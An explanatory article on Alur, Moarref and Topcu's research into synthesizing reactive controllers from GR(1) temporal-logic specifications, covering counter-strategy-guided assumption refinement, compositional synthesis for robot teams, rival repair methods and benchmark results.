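# Rajeev Alur, Salar Moarref and Ufuk Topcu on synthesizing controllers from temporal logic

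## What is reactive synthesis, and why can a specification be impossible to meet?

Reactive synthesis means automatically constructing a controller that meets a formal specification however its environment behaves. The environment is everything that supplies inputs the controller cannot choose, such as people, other robots, or the devices on a computer bus. Between 2013 and 2018, Rajeev Alur, Salar Moarref and Ufuk Topcu worked together on making reactive synthesis practical. Alur is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Moarref was then a doctoral student. Topcu, an aerospace engineer, moved from Pennsylvania to the University of Texas at Austin during those years.

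The older way to get a trustworthy controller is to design one by hand and then check it. Moarref (2016) describes this in *Compositional Reactive Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems* as a cycle in which a verification tool exhaustively searches a model of the system for errors, the designer fixes them, and the fixes often introduce new ones. Synthesis instead constructs a controller that is correct from the start. Whether the controller can be trusted then depends entirely on the specification, and often no controller can meet the first draft.

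### Always, eventually, next

Alur, Moarref and Topcu write their specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds words about time to ordinary true-or-false logic. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of states, one state per time step. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain the logic with a mobile robot on an office floor that has a kitchen, a meeting room, a charger and a wifi router. In that setting the three main operators work like this:

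- "Always" requires a condition at every step. "Always within wifi range" rules out even a brief trip beyond the signal.
- "Eventually" requires a condition at some step, now or later. "Eventually at the charger" obliges the robot to get there but sets no deadline.
- "Next" requires a condition one step later. "Always, if the robot is in the kitchen, then next it is in the meeting room" sends it to the meeting room straight after every kitchen visit.

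The operators can be nested, so a patrol can be written as "always eventually in the kitchen", which means that at every moment the robot has another kitchen visit ahead and therefore goes there infinitely often. The order of the operators also matters, because "always not on the wet floor" keeps the robot off the wet floor, while "not always on the wet floor" only requires it to be somewhere else at some point.

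### A game between system and environment

Synthesis can be stated mathematically as a game. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) uses a version in which the environment controls the input variables and the system controls the output variables. At each step, the environment picks input values that its rules allow, and the system then picks output values that its own rules allow. A player with no legal move loses. If play goes on forever, the system wins when the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification.

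A strategy is a rule that picks a player's next move based on the play so far. A winning strategy for the system succeeds against every permitted sequence of inputs, so it is a correct controller. A finite-state machine can carry it out. A specification is realizable if such a strategy exists.

How hard it is to find the strategy depends on the form of the specification. Alur, Moarref and Topcu mostly use a restricted form called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification is an implication: if the environment satisfies the assumptions, then the system satisfies the guarantees. The assumptions and the guarantees each consist of initial conditions, rules that hold at every step, and goals that must come true infinitely often. The step rules cover both safety conditions ("never in the same cell") and permitted transitions ("from cell 1, next in cell 2 or 3"). An assumption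 about transitions may constrain the next inputs but not the next outputs, because the system chooses those.

Moarref illustrates the form with two robots on a two-by-two grid, with cells 1 and 2 in the top row and cells 3 and 4 below. The system controls robot R1, and robot R2 is the environment.

| Part | Assumptions about R2 | Guarantees of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | R2 starts in cell 4 | R1 starts in cell 1 |
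| Rules for every step | R2 moves to a neighbouring cell, not diagonally | R1 moves to a neighbouring cell, not diagonally, and never shares a cell with R2 |
| Goal, infinitely often | R2 is in cell 3 | R1 is in cell 3 |

### What the restriction buys

The classical method for synthesis from unrestricted LTL translates the formula into an automaton that reads infinite sequences, then makes it deterministic. Each step can increase the size exponentially, so the running time can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. No method avoids this in the worst case, because the realizability problem for general LTL is complete for doubly exponential time. Bloem and colleagues recall that this result led many practitioners to dismiss synthesis as hopeless.

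GR(1) games take far less computation to solve. With *m* goals among the assumptions, *n* goals among the guarantees and *N* states, the algorithm of Bloem and colleagues needs on the order of *mnN*² steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. Its basic operation finds all the states from which the system can force play into a given set in one move. Repeating this operation backwards from the system's first goal yields the states from which the system can reach that goal in finitely many moves. The algorithm also keeps states from which the system can hold play forever in a region where one of the environment's goals is never met, because the assumptions then fail and the specification holds regardless of the guarantees. It then requires that the system, on reaching the first goal, be able to reach the second, and so on around to the first again. It discards states that fail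 and repeats until nothing changes. The system can win from exactly the states that remain, and the sets computed along the way supply the controller, which needs only a counter to track the goal it is pursuing.

The time GR(1) synthesis takes is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states doubles with every Boolean variable, so twenty variables make about a million states. This is why *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) can describe the time as polynomial and *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) can describe it as singly exponential, and both are right. GR(1) removes one exponential but not this growth in the number of states, which is why Alur, Moarref and Topcu later turned to solving multi-robot problems in parts.

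Robot planners began using this fragment in the 2000s. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) use it because it can express many complex robot behaviours and because computing controllers from its formulas is tractable. They divide the robot's workspace into cells, treat sensor readings as yes-or-no inputs, and write tasks such as visiting four rooms in any order, staying out of a corridor, or going to a certain room on seeing a certain person. The fragment cannot directly express "eventually always", which means that a condition becomes true at some unknown time and stays true. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that they could still write most specifications they encountered in the fragment, either directly or after translation.

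The guarantee they obtain is conditional, because the controller may do anything if the environment breaks an assumption. The approach is still used despite this limitation. *Realizability Is Not Enough* uses GR(1) synthesis to produce a state machine that runs a robot on ROS 2, a common robot software framework.

### Satisfiable but unrealizable

A specification can be impossible to meet in two ways. It is unsatisfiable if no sequence of inputs and outputs would meet it. For example, a robot cannot always be in the kitchen and eventually be in the lab. It is unrealizable if no controller can meet it against every permitted behaviour of the environment. Every unsatisfiable specification is also unrealizable, but some unrealizable specifications are satisfiable, and these are the interesting cases. According to Bloem and colleagues, some early attempts to synthesize programs from temporal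 logic reduced synthesis to satisfiability and so did not treat the environment as an adversary.

The specification for Moarref's small grid is satisfiable because the two robots could take turns in cell 3, but no controller can guarantee that it is met. If R2 shuttles between cells 4 and 3 forever, it keeps every assumption, yet R1 never reaches its goal. Both robots must move at every step, and every move leads from cells 1 and 4 to cells 2 and 3, or back. R1 can therefore reach cell 3 only at odd-numbered steps, when R2 is always there. The task becomes possible if we also assume that R2 is in cell 2 infinitely often. Nothing in the table looks unreasonable, and finding the fault takes some thought about odd and even steps.

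R2's shuttle is a counter-strategy: a strategy by which the environment makes every possible controller violate the specification. For specifications of this kind, either the controller or the environment always has a winning strategy, so a counter-strategy exists whenever no controller can meet the specification. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) point out in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* that nobody can execute or simulate an unrealizable specification to see what goes wrong. A counter-strategy at least shows the failure, which helps with debugging. The tool RATSY computes counter-strategies automatically for GR(1) specifications, but for larger systems they can be hard for a person to understand.

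### Request, clear, grant

The running example in the 2013 paper, which Alur and colleagues borrow from earlier work by Li and others, is a small piece of signalling logic. The environment controls two signals, "request" and "clear". The system controls "grant" and "valid". There are no assumptions, and the system has four guarantees:

1. Always, if request is high, then from the next step on grant is eventually high.
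2. Always, if clear or grant is high, then next grant is low.
3. Always, if clear is high, then valid is low.
4. Always eventually, grant and valid are high together.

As written, the first guarantee does not have any of the three GR(1) shapes. Adding a variable that records whether a request is pending fixes this. The guarantee then becomes the goal that, infinitely often, either a grant occurs or no request is pending. Bloem and colleagues show that GR(1) can handle conditions on the past in this way.

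The four guarantees are compatible. If clear stays low, the system can raise grant and valid together every other step. Each request then gets its grant, no two grants are consecutive, and valid grants occur infinitely often.

If the environment holds the clear signal high forever, the third guarantee requires valid to stay low. Grant and valid are then never high together, so the fourth guarantee fails. The system can avoid this only by raising valid while clear is high, which breaks the third guarantee, so no controller can meet the specification.

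The counter-strategy that RATSY returns also holds request high. The environment does not need this to win, but it makes the first guarantee fail too. The second guarantee forces grant low from the second step onward, so the request at the first step is never granted.

The designer presumably thinks of "clear" as an occasional reset. The specification doesn't state this assumption, so synthesis has to allow for an environment that keeps the signal on forever. Alur and colleagues regard this as the common case, because designers have only a rough model of the environment early on and easily leave assumptions out. They fix this by deriving the missing assumptions from the counter-strategy.

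### Winning for the wrong reason

Adding assumptions always makes the system's task easier, sometimes so easy that the specification becomes worthless. A GR(1) specification is an implication, and an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. Suppose a designer adds two assumptions to the example, that clear is always high and that clear is low infinitely often. No environment can satisfy both, so the specification is realizable, but every controller meets it, including one that never issues a grant. Alur and colleagues therefore accept a set of added assumptions, called a refinement, only if it is consistent, meaning that some behaviour of the environment satisfies the old and new assumptions together.

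Even if the assumptions are consistent, the system can sometimes satisfy a specification by making the environment violate them. Bloem and colleagues give an example with one input *x* and one output *y*. The assumptions are that *x* is always true and that *x* and *y* are equal infinitely often. The guarantees are that the system copies *x* into *y* at every step and makes *y* false infinitely often. The system cannot meet both guarantees if *x* is always true. Yet the plain implication from assumptions to guarantees is realizable, because the system can set *y* to the opposite of *x* forever. This breaks the copying guarantee, but it also keeps *x* and *y* from ever being equal, which violates the second assumption.

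Their answer is a stricter reading, under which the system must follow its step rules for as long as the environment has followed its own. This makes the example unrealizable, which alerts the designer to the problem. However, the system can still win by making legal moves that stop the environment from reaching its goals. *Realizability Is Not Enough* cites later synthesis methods that address this by keeping it possible for the environment to satisfy its assumptions.

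### The papers

Alur, Moarref and Topcu's first paper together, on counter-strategies, appeared in October 2013 at the Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design conference in Portland, Oregon. In 2015, their *Pattern-Based Refinement of Assume-Guarantee Specifications in Reactive Synthesis* extended the repair method to systems of two components, where one component's assumptions have to match what the other can guarantee.

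Two papers followed in 2016. *Compositional Synthesis with Parametric Reactive Controllers*, which the three presented in Vienna in April, describes how to assemble a controller from a library of reusable ones, such as a routine that takes a vehicle across any intersection. *Compositional Synthesis of Reactive Controllers for Multi-agent Systems*, from the Computer Aided Verification conference in Toronto in July, covers teams of robots. Moarref completed the dissertation under Alur and Topcu the same year, and all of its results appear in the joint papers. The journal *Information and Computation* published the last paper in the series, *Compositional and symbolic synthesis of reactive controllers for multi-agent systems*, in 2018.

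## How can a counter-strategy reveal a missing assumption?

A counter-strategy shows how the environment wins. If a statement is true of every run of the counter-strategy, then requiring the environment to satisfy its negation rules out that counter-strategy. The 2013 repair algorithm by Alur and colleagues extracts such statements from the counter-strategy, negates them, and offers the negations to the designer as candidate assumptions.

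### From counter-strategy to candidate

RATSY outputs a counter-strategy as a finite-state machine. Each state fixes the values of the environment's signals, and the system's response determines which state comes next. The algorithm reduces this machine to a graph of states and arrows, then searches the graph for patterns, which are temporal formulas of fixed form that hold on every run. It uses three forms, each chosen because its negation is a legal GR(1) assumption. In the table, P and Q are sets of states.

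| Pattern that holds on every run | Negation, used as a candidate assumption |
|---|---|
| Eventually always in P | Always eventually outside P |
| Eventually in P | Always outside P |
| Eventually in P and next in Q | Always, if in P, then next outside Q |

Assumptions have to be about signals, so the algorithm next replaces each state with the values of the environment's signals in that state. The designer chooses which signals to use for each form. Leaving out a signal only makes the description of a state less specific, so the formula still holds on every run. Using fewer signals gives shorter formulas, but the resulting assumptions can restrict the environment more.

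Every candidate rules out the counter-strategy it came from, but the environment may have another. The algorithm therefore discards any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions, adds each remaining one to the specification in turn, and tests whether the result is realizable. If it isn't, the algorithm computes a counter-strategy for the enlarged specification and derives further candidates from that. The search is breadth-first, trying single assumptions before pairs and pairs before triples, down to a depth that the user sets.

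### Searching a four-state graph

Alur and colleagues illustrate the graph search with four states. The start state q0 leads to q1 or q3. States q1 and q2 lead to each other, and q3 leads only to itself. After q0, a run either alternates between q1 and q2 forever or stays in q3 forever.

To find the "eventually" patterns, the algorithm looks for sets of states that no run can avoid, starting with the smallest sets. It tests a set by deleting its states and checking whether a run from q0 can still reach a cycle. Deleting q1 leaves the loop at q3, so a run can avoid q1. Deleting q3 leaves the cycle between q1 and q2, so a run can avoid q3. Deleting both q1 and q3 leaves q0 with no outgoing transition, and deleting q2 and q3 leaves only a dead end at q1. The algorithm therefore finds the unavoidable sets {q0}, {q1, q3} and {q2, q3}. It skips {q1, q2, q3} because that set contains a smaller unavoidable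 set.

The other two forms take less work. For "eventually always", the algorithm collects all the states on a cycle, here q1, q2 and q3. For "eventually in P and next in Q", it takes each unavoidable set as P and the states one step after it as Q. For example, the set {q1, q3} gives "eventually in q1 or q3, and next in q2 or q3".

The algorithm prefers small sets because they give strong patterns, and negating a stronger pattern gives a weaker assumption, which leaves the environment more freedom. This holds because if A implies B, then "not B" implies "not A". Suppose that on every run of some counter-strategy, clear is at some point high while request is low. Negating this pattern gives the assumption that clear is never high while request is low. Every run also satisfies the weaker pattern that clear is at some point high, but negating that would give the stronger assumption that clear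 is never high at all.

Alur and colleagues prove that for any formula of the three forms that holds on all runs, their procedures find one at least as strong. The proof, given in a technical report, applies when the sets have no size limit. In practice the user sets a limit *β*, because the time to search a graph with |Q| states and |δ| arrows grows as |Q|^*β*(|Q| + |δ|). The resulting assumptions are the weakest only among those with the given form and the chosen signals, so a weaker repair of another form may exist.

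### Repairing the request, clear and grant example

The first counter-strategy for the signalling example holds request and clear high forever. One candidate assumption, "request is low infinitely often", rules it out. But the specification stays unrealizable because the real problem is that clear can stay high forever, which this assumption still allows. RATSY's next counter-strategy lowers request every third step and keeps clear high throughout.

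A designer might now try the assumption "clear is low infinitely often", which also negates a pattern in the new counter-strategy. This is not enough either, because the environment can alternate clear between high and low, starting with high. Whenever clear is high, valid has to be low in the same step and grant has to be low in the next, so grant and valid are never high together.

Alur and colleagues list three refinements that do work:

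- Request and clear are never high together, and clear is never high while request is low.
- If request is high, next clear is low, and if request is low, next clear is low.
- Request is low infinitely often, clear is never high while request is low, and if request is low, next clear is low.

Since request is always either high or low, the refinement at the top of the list bans clear altogether, and the one below it bans clear from the second step onward. Both make the specification realizable by abolishing the reset signal. The refinement with three assumptions is milder, and a controller can meet the specification under it as follows:

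1. The controller waits for a step at which request is low. The assumptions provide infinitely many of these, and clear is low both at that step and at the next.
2. If it is not already issuing a valid grant at that step, it keeps grant low.
3. One step later it raises grant and valid together. The rule on grants permits this because clear and grant were both low a step earlier, and the rule on valid permits it because clear is low now.

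Valid grants therefore occur infinitely often, and every request eventually gets one. The environment can still use clear, but after the first step it can do so only when request is high and was also high one step before. The algorithm has no information about whether a designer would want a reset that works only during a sustained request.

### A lift and a computer bus

Alur and colleagues tested the method on two case studies. One is a controller for a lift that serves three floors. The environment presses the buttons, a pressed button stays lit until the lift arrives, and the lift may move up only if some button is pressed. This specification is realizable, but it becomes unrealizable when the designer also requires the lift to visit every floor infinitely often, because the environment can win by never pressing a button.

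The algorithm derived three candidate assumptions from this one counter-strategy. One, that some button is pressed at every step, contradicts the initial condition that no button is pressed. The specification can be repaired with either of the other two, that someone presses a button infinitely often or that a press immediately follows every idle step. Alur and colleagues consider the "infinitely often" assumption more reasonable. In the template method of Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011), the user supplies formulas with blanks for the signals. Finding the "infinitely often" assumption with that method would require a template with three blanks, which produces eight candidates, only one of which fits the counter-strategy.

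The other case study is the arbiter of ARM's Advanced High-performance Bus, which connects components on a chip. The arbiter decides which component may use the bus, and can switch to another only when a "ready" signal is high. Alur and colleagues took a working specification from RATSY's example files and deleted the assumption that ready is high infinitely often. Their algorithm recovered the assumption after generating five candidates from one counter-strategy with five states. To find all refinements of at most two assumptions, it processed five counter-strategies, the largest with 25 states, and generated fewer than nine candidates from each. Generating candidates took 28.6 percent of the computing time for the bus and 0.6 percent for the lift.

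These results show that the search can be small, but the tests were favourable. In both cases, Alur, Moarref and Topcu introduced the fault into a specification that had worked. For the bus, they also named ready as the only signal to use in assumptions of the "infinitely often" form, which nearly gave the algorithm the answer. Another refinement it found forbids a component from requesting the bus after the first step. Like the ban on clear, this is a valid repair that defeats the purpose of the design.

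### What the search can miss

The algorithm is sound, meaning any refinement it returns is consistent and makes the specification realizable. It is not complete, so a search can fail even when a repair exists. The repair may lie beyond the depth limit, need larger sets of states than the user allows, or involve signals the user did not choose.

In their 2015 paper, Alur and colleagues prove that finding all the minimal sets that every run visits infinitely often is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. Finding all the minimal sets behind the "eventually" patterns is also NP-hard. The 2013 search takes polynomial time with a fixed limit on set size, but it misses sets larger than that limit.

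The 2015 paper uses a shortcut that may find only some of the patterns. Starting from the initial state, it computes the set of states that runs can occupy after each step, until a set repeats. Every run keeps visiting each set in the repeating part. On the four-state graph, the sequence is {q0}, {q1, q3}, {q2, q3} and then {q1, q3} again, so the shortcut happens to find the same three sets as the full search. The worst case is still exponential, but the authors report that the shortcut finished faster in their experiments.

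They also shrink the graph before searching it by merging all states that agree on the chosen signals. In the paper's two-robot case study, this cut one counter-strategy from 576 states to 12. However, the merged graph can contain runs that the original lacks. Alur and colleagues show this with a ring of four states in which signals *a* and *b* take the values "neither", "*b* only", "*a* only" and "*b* only". Every run of the ring at some point goes from "*b* only" to "*a* only". Merging the two "*b* only" states adds a run that alternates between "neither" and "*b* only" forever, so this pattern no longer holds. The merged graph satisfies only a weaker pattern, in which every run at some point goes from "*b* only" to either "*a* only" or "neither". A weaker pattern gives a stronger assumption, so merging states can lead to a repair that restricts the environment more.

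The 2015 paper also applies pattern inference to winning strategies for the system. A formula that holds on every run of such a strategy is a guarantee the component already provides, so another component can rely on it.

### Rival ways to find an assumption

Alur and colleagues place their 2013 method between two earlier ones. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) handle unrestricted LTL and compute an assumption that is as weak as possible. Their result is an automaton over infinite sequences, which may have no equivalent LTL formula and can be hard for a designer to read. Li and colleagues produce readable formulas, but the number of ways to fill in their templates grows exponentially with the number of signals. Alur and colleagues derive their formulas from the counter-strategy, so the maximum number of candidates does not depend on how many signals the user selects.

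The user still has to select the signals. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2017) object, in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, that a user who does not already know which signals cause the problem may get assumptions that restrict the environment without addressing the problem. They point out that, for the bus, a poor choice could yield an assumption about the type of transfer or about locked access. Either would rule out the first counter-strategy without bringing the specification any closer to being realizable.

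They also argue that a pattern need not hold on every run. The environment must satisfy its assumptions however the system plays, so a new assumption eliminates a counter-strategy by excluding even one of the counter-strategy's runs. On the four-state graph, the 2013 method yields the assumption that neither q1 nor q3 follows q0. Ruling out q1 alone would be enough, because the system could steer play towards q1, and an environment following the counter-strategy would then break the assumption. The 2013 assumptions are therefore stronger than necessary.

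Cavezza and Alrajeh's method picks one run at random and writes it, together with the assumptions, as a logical formula without temporal operators. It writes the guarantees as a second formula. The two formulas contradict each other because the run violates the guarantees. A theorem of logic then provides an interpolant, which is a formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that the two share. The interpolant explains the failure, and its negation, translated back into temporal logic, gives candidate assumptions without anyone having to choose signals.

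Interpolation produced the same two useful repairs for the lift as the 2013 method. It found 17, 8 and 80 repairs for versions of the bus with two, four and eight components competing for access, respectively. One repair of the smallest version requires ready to be high at least every second step, which is stronger than the deleted assumption that Alur and colleagues had recovered with a hint. Interpolation fails when the interpolant cannot be split into separate conditions on each state and on inputs and outputs. It can also generate assumptions about only the system's outputs, which hardly make sense as constraints on an environment.

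### Removing superfluous assumptions

Breadth-first search only adds assumptions, even when a later one makes an earlier one unnecessary. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, show this on a variant of the request, clear and grant example. Interpolation first produces the assumption that clear is low infinitely often, which is too weak, and then adds that if valid is low, clear is low at the next step. The second assumption is sufficient on its own because the controller can keep grant and valid low for two steps and then raise both.

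To fix this, they record which counter-strategies each assumption eliminates. When the algorithm adds a new assumption, it drops any older one whose counter-strategies the rest already eliminate. They ran this for 24 hours on each of six specifications, three for the bus and three for robots, and compared it with plain breadth-first search. Neither search took its candidates from the 2013 patterns, so the comparison tests only the search procedure.

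The new search found shorter repairs, but fewer of them. For a robot that sorts Lego pieces by colour, breadth-first search found 28 repairs, most often with five assumptions. The new search found 22, each with a single assumption, and 26 of the 28 longer repairs contained one of these. For the bus with eight components, breadth-first search found ten repairs and the new search found none. A hybrid that keeps both the trimmed and the untrimmed candidates found three, one of which was contained in all ten.

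Alur and colleagues had described the size of the explicit counter-strategy graph as a problem. Cavezza and colleagues also mention that Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) replace the graph with a more compact structure that merges many of its states.

### Repair after deployment

Alur and colleagues repair a specification before any controller exists. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 start later, when a running controller meets behaviour that its assumptions exclude. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after such a violation. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with shields, components that block a learning agent's unsafe actions. A shield's behaviour is undefined once an assumption fails. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) still uses counter-strategies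 for diagnosis. It searches for short environment strategies that defeat every controller, with inputs that are either fixed in advance or depend on earlier moves.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* criticizes writing assumptions mainly to make a specification realizable, since they may not describe the real environment. Its method weakens assumptions to fit what the controller has observed. In its example, the environment can switch off a bus arbiter. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active and guarantees that an inactive arbiter grants nothing. When the arbiter turns out to be inactive at the first step, an earlier repair method deletes both the assumption and that guarantee. A better repair is to assume that the arbiter is active infinitely often, which preserves every guarantee. The 2013 algorithm could find this repair too. Once the broken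 assumption is deleted, the environment can win by keeping the arbiter inactive forever, and negating that pattern gives the needed assumption.

The paper mentions another repair that keeps all the guarantees by assuming that the arbiter is active whenever it grants access. This assumption is logically equivalent to the guarantee that an inactive arbiter grants nothing. If a component requests the bus and the arbiter then stays inactive forever, the controller can satisfy the specification only by granting access anyway, which breaks the assumption. The 2013 consistency check would not catch this, because it tests only whether some behaviour satisfies all the assumptions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* describes a stricter test, well-separation analysis, which detects specifications whose assumptions the controller can falsify. In the 2013 case studies, the added assumptions avoided the problem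 by using only the environment's signals, since a controller cannot break such an assumption by its own moves. Cavezza and Alrajeh consider that restriction a weakness, because it also excludes some valid repairs.

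## How can controllers for several robots be synthesized in parts?

A designer can't ensure that an assumption about the outside world holds. But if one robot's environment includes another robot that the designer also controls, the designer can make an assumption about that robot true by requiring the robot to guarantee it. Alur and colleagues used this idea in their 2015 method for compositional synthesis, which solves a synthesis problem in smaller parts and combines the solutions. Even small teams can need this approach because the number of joint positions grows quickly as robots are added. On an 8 by 8 grid, two robots have 4,096 joint positions and four have almost 17 million.

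### Turning an assumption into a guarantee

The 2015 method applies to a system of two components. The designer splits a realizable specification for the whole system into one local specification per component. The second component's behaviour may depend on the first's, but not the other way round. This rules out circular dependencies, in which each component keeps its guarantee only while the other does. The first component's specification is realizable but the second's is not, so the algorithm looks for an assumption that makes the second specification realizable and that the first component can guarantee while still meeting its own specification.

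The paper's example is a room with cells 1 to 4 in the top row and cells 5 to 8 below. Robot R1 starts in cell 1 and robot R2 in cell 8. At each step a robot may stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Both must visit cell 4 infinitely often, and they must never share a cell. R1's local specification ignores R2, while R2's includes avoiding R1 but assumes nothing about R1 except its starting cell. R1 can therefore prevent R2 from meeting its specification by moving to cell 4 and staying there forever.

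Pattern inference on this counter-strategy gives three candidate assumptions: R1 is outside cell 4 infinitely often, R1 is never in cell 4, or R1 always leaves cell 4 one step after being there. Any one of them makes R2's specification realizable, but R1 cannot guarantee the second because it has to go to cell 4 itself.

Alur and colleagues propose three versions of the search that differ in how much they use R1's strategy. Suppose R1 drives along the top row to cell 4 and then shuttles between cells 3 and 4.

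- With no knowledge of this strategy, the algorithm repairs R2's specification from counter-strategies alone and then checks whether R1 can guarantee the result. It can return the assumption that R1 always leaves cell 4 after one step, which the shuttle already satisfies.
- With partial knowledge, the algorithm extracts formulas from R1's strategy, such as "R1 is in cell 3 infinitely often", and keeps those that rule out the counter-strategy against R2. It can also add a guarantee that R1's current strategy violates, which forces R1 to use another. For example, forbidding R1 to stay in cells 3 and 4 forever can make it patrol the whole top row.
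- With full knowledge, the algorithm gives R2 the whole of R1's strategy as assumptions. If R2's specification is still unrealizable, R2 cannot succeed while R1 keeps that strategy, so the algorithm looks for a different one.

### What knowing the other robot's strategy is worth

The paper compares the three versions on a 5 by 5 grid with four wall cells. Each robot must keep visiting a goal in a room behind a door. The environment opens and closes the two doors, and each is open infinitely often. The robots may not share a cell or swap places. Alur and colleagues set the algorithms to find every refinement within a given search depth. "Merged" means the algorithm first merged states that agree on R1's location.

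| Knowledge of R1's strategy | States | Search depth | Minutes | Refinements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not merged | 1 | 17.18 | 4 |
| None | Merged | 3 | 173.05 | 3 |
| None | Not merged | 3 | 869.84 | 589 |
| Partial | Merged | 1 | 69.21 | 2 |
| Partial | Not merged | 1 | 73.78 | 2 |
| Full | Merged | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Full | Not merged | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

Full knowledge reduced the time to about a second or less, because R2 could win immediately and there was no counter-strategy to analyse. But extra information did not always save time. At depth 1 without merging, the search with partial knowledge took four times as long as with no knowledge and found fewer refinements, after processing 19 counter-strategies instead of one.

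A controller for R2 that is synthesized with full knowledge of R1's strategy may work only against that exact strategy, so R2 may need a new controller if the designer changes R1's. An assumption found without that knowledge is more likely to hold after such a change. In the experiment, one such assumption is that R1 never enters cells 7, 12 or 16, and R2's controller remains correct with any R1 that can guarantee this. Like the 2013 search, none of the three versions is complete.

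### One small game for each requirement

In some tasks, neither robot can choose its strategy before the other. Moarref gives the example of two cars that must keep visiting different places while staying within two steps of each other. The cars have to decide together, which is hard to express if each treats the other as part of its environment.

Alur and colleagues' 2016 method for robot teams handles such tasks without refining any specification. When an objective consists of several requirements joined by "and", the method turns each one into a safety game instead of a GR(1) game. In a safety game, the system wins if it never runs out of legal moves. A requirement to eventually reach some place becomes a safety game once it has a deadline, because missing the deadline can count as having no legal move.

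Safety games are useful here because each winnable one has a maximally permissive strategy, which allows every action after which the player can still win. The algorithm computes this strategy by starting with all states and repeatedly removing those from which the player cannot ensure that play stays in the remaining set. The strategy allows any action that can lead only to states in the final set. This does not work for goals without a deadline, because a player who may always postpone the goal could postpone it forever.

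The paper illustrates the method with three controlled robots, R1, R2 and R3, and an uncontrolled robot, R4. Each controlled robot must avoid R4, R1 and R2 must avoid each other, and so must R2 and R3. These five requirements give five games with two robots each, in place of one game with four. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It solves each small game and computes the maximally permissive strategy.
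2. It intersects the strategies. In each joint position, the team may take a joint action only if every small game's strategy allows its part of that action.
3. It projects the result back onto the small games. An action survives in a small game only if it is part of an allowed joint action for at least one placement of the other robots.
4. If the projection removed any actions, the algorithm solves the restricted games again. It stops when nothing changes or when some game has become impossible to win.

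The process has to repeat because a restriction in one game can affect another. Suppose R2 can never safely enter a certain corridor, wherever R4 is. Projection then removes that move from the game between R1 and R2 as well. If the corridor was R2's only way to make room for R1, some positions that looked safe are no longer safe, and the algorithm has to solve that game again.

When the loop stops, the algorithm picks one allowed joint action for each position and gives each robot its part. In their 2018 article, Alur and colleagues describe this as a principle of least commitment, meaning that no robot commits to a single action until the algorithm has combined all the requirements.

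### Is the combined strategy always winning?

The loop must end, because there are finitely many actions and every round except the last removes some. To show that the result is correct, Alur and colleagues consider a play in which the team follows the combined strategy. The robots in each small game are then following a winning strategy for that game, so the play meets every small game's requirement and therefore the whole objective.

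This argument works for plays that go on forever, but it does not prove that the team always has a joint action available. For example, three controlled robots might all have to move at once into the same two free cells, with at most one robot per cell. Any two can move safely by choosing different cells, so every two-robot game allows it, but all three cannot. Projection can miss this conflict because it keeps a pair's action if the action is compatible with at least one position of the third robot, even if the third robot is not there. The published loop can therefore stop with a combined strategy that allows no action from the robots' current positions.

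Checking the combined strategy for such dead ends would fix this problem, but it requires computing steps of the full game, which the method avoids to save time. An earlier compositional algorithm by Filiot, Jin and Raskin (2011) does compute such steps. When Alur and colleagues tried this in their experiments, it was often slower than solving the whole problem at once.

The 2018 article keeps the same algorithm and adds a proof that it is complete. The proof mainly shows that the loop never discards a strategy that wins the full game, because the strategy's projections survive every round. Completeness also depends on how the method turns a general LTL formula into a safety game. The method translates the formula into an automaton with rejecting states that a correct run visits only finitely often, and limits the number of visits. Completeness requires a high limit, but in practice the algorithm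 starts with a low one and raises it as needed.

### Where splitting saves time

The tests use square grids with obstacles that leave two narrow corridors. The robots must meet up to three requirements: avoid collisions, keep a formation in which each robot shares a row or column with the next, and reach the bottom row by a deadline. The centralized method solves one game for the whole system. Both methods store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, a compact graph format. The comparison slightly favours the centralized method, because both methods used the variable ordering that suited the centralized one best.

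The table shows selected results from the two papers and Moarref's dissertation. With a limited view, the controlled robots see an uncontrolled robot only when it is in an adjacent cell.

| Controlled robots | Uncontrolled robots | Requirements | Grid | View | Centralized | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Collisions | 128 × 128 | Full | 93 ms | 101 ms |
| 2 | 1 | Collisions, formation | 32 × 32 | Full | 5.6 s | 14.8 s |
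| 2 | 1 | All three | 32 × 32 | Full | 155.8 min | 33.1 s |
| 3 | 1 | All three | 8 × 8 | Full | 88.9 min | 28.4 s |
| 1 | 2 | All three | 128 × 128 | Full | Out of memory | 3.5 s |
| 3 | 2 | All three | 8 × 8 | Full | Out of memory | 12.7 min |
| 2 | 1 | All three | 8 × 8 | Limited | 344.5 s | 129.9 s |
| 3 | 1 | All three | 10 × 10 | Limited | Timed out | 39.6 min |

The centralized method was slightly faster with one controlled robot, one uncontrolled robot and only collisions to avoid, a problem with almost nothing to split. With two controlled robots on the 32 by 32 grid, the compositional method was about 280 times faster. Most of that advantage comes from the deadline. Without it, the centralized method needed only 5.6 seconds and was faster than the compositional one. A likely reason is that each deadline concerns a single robot, so the compositional method can count that robot's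 steps in a separate game, while the centralized method must track all the robots' counts and positions together. The large speed-ups therefore depend on requirements that separate well.

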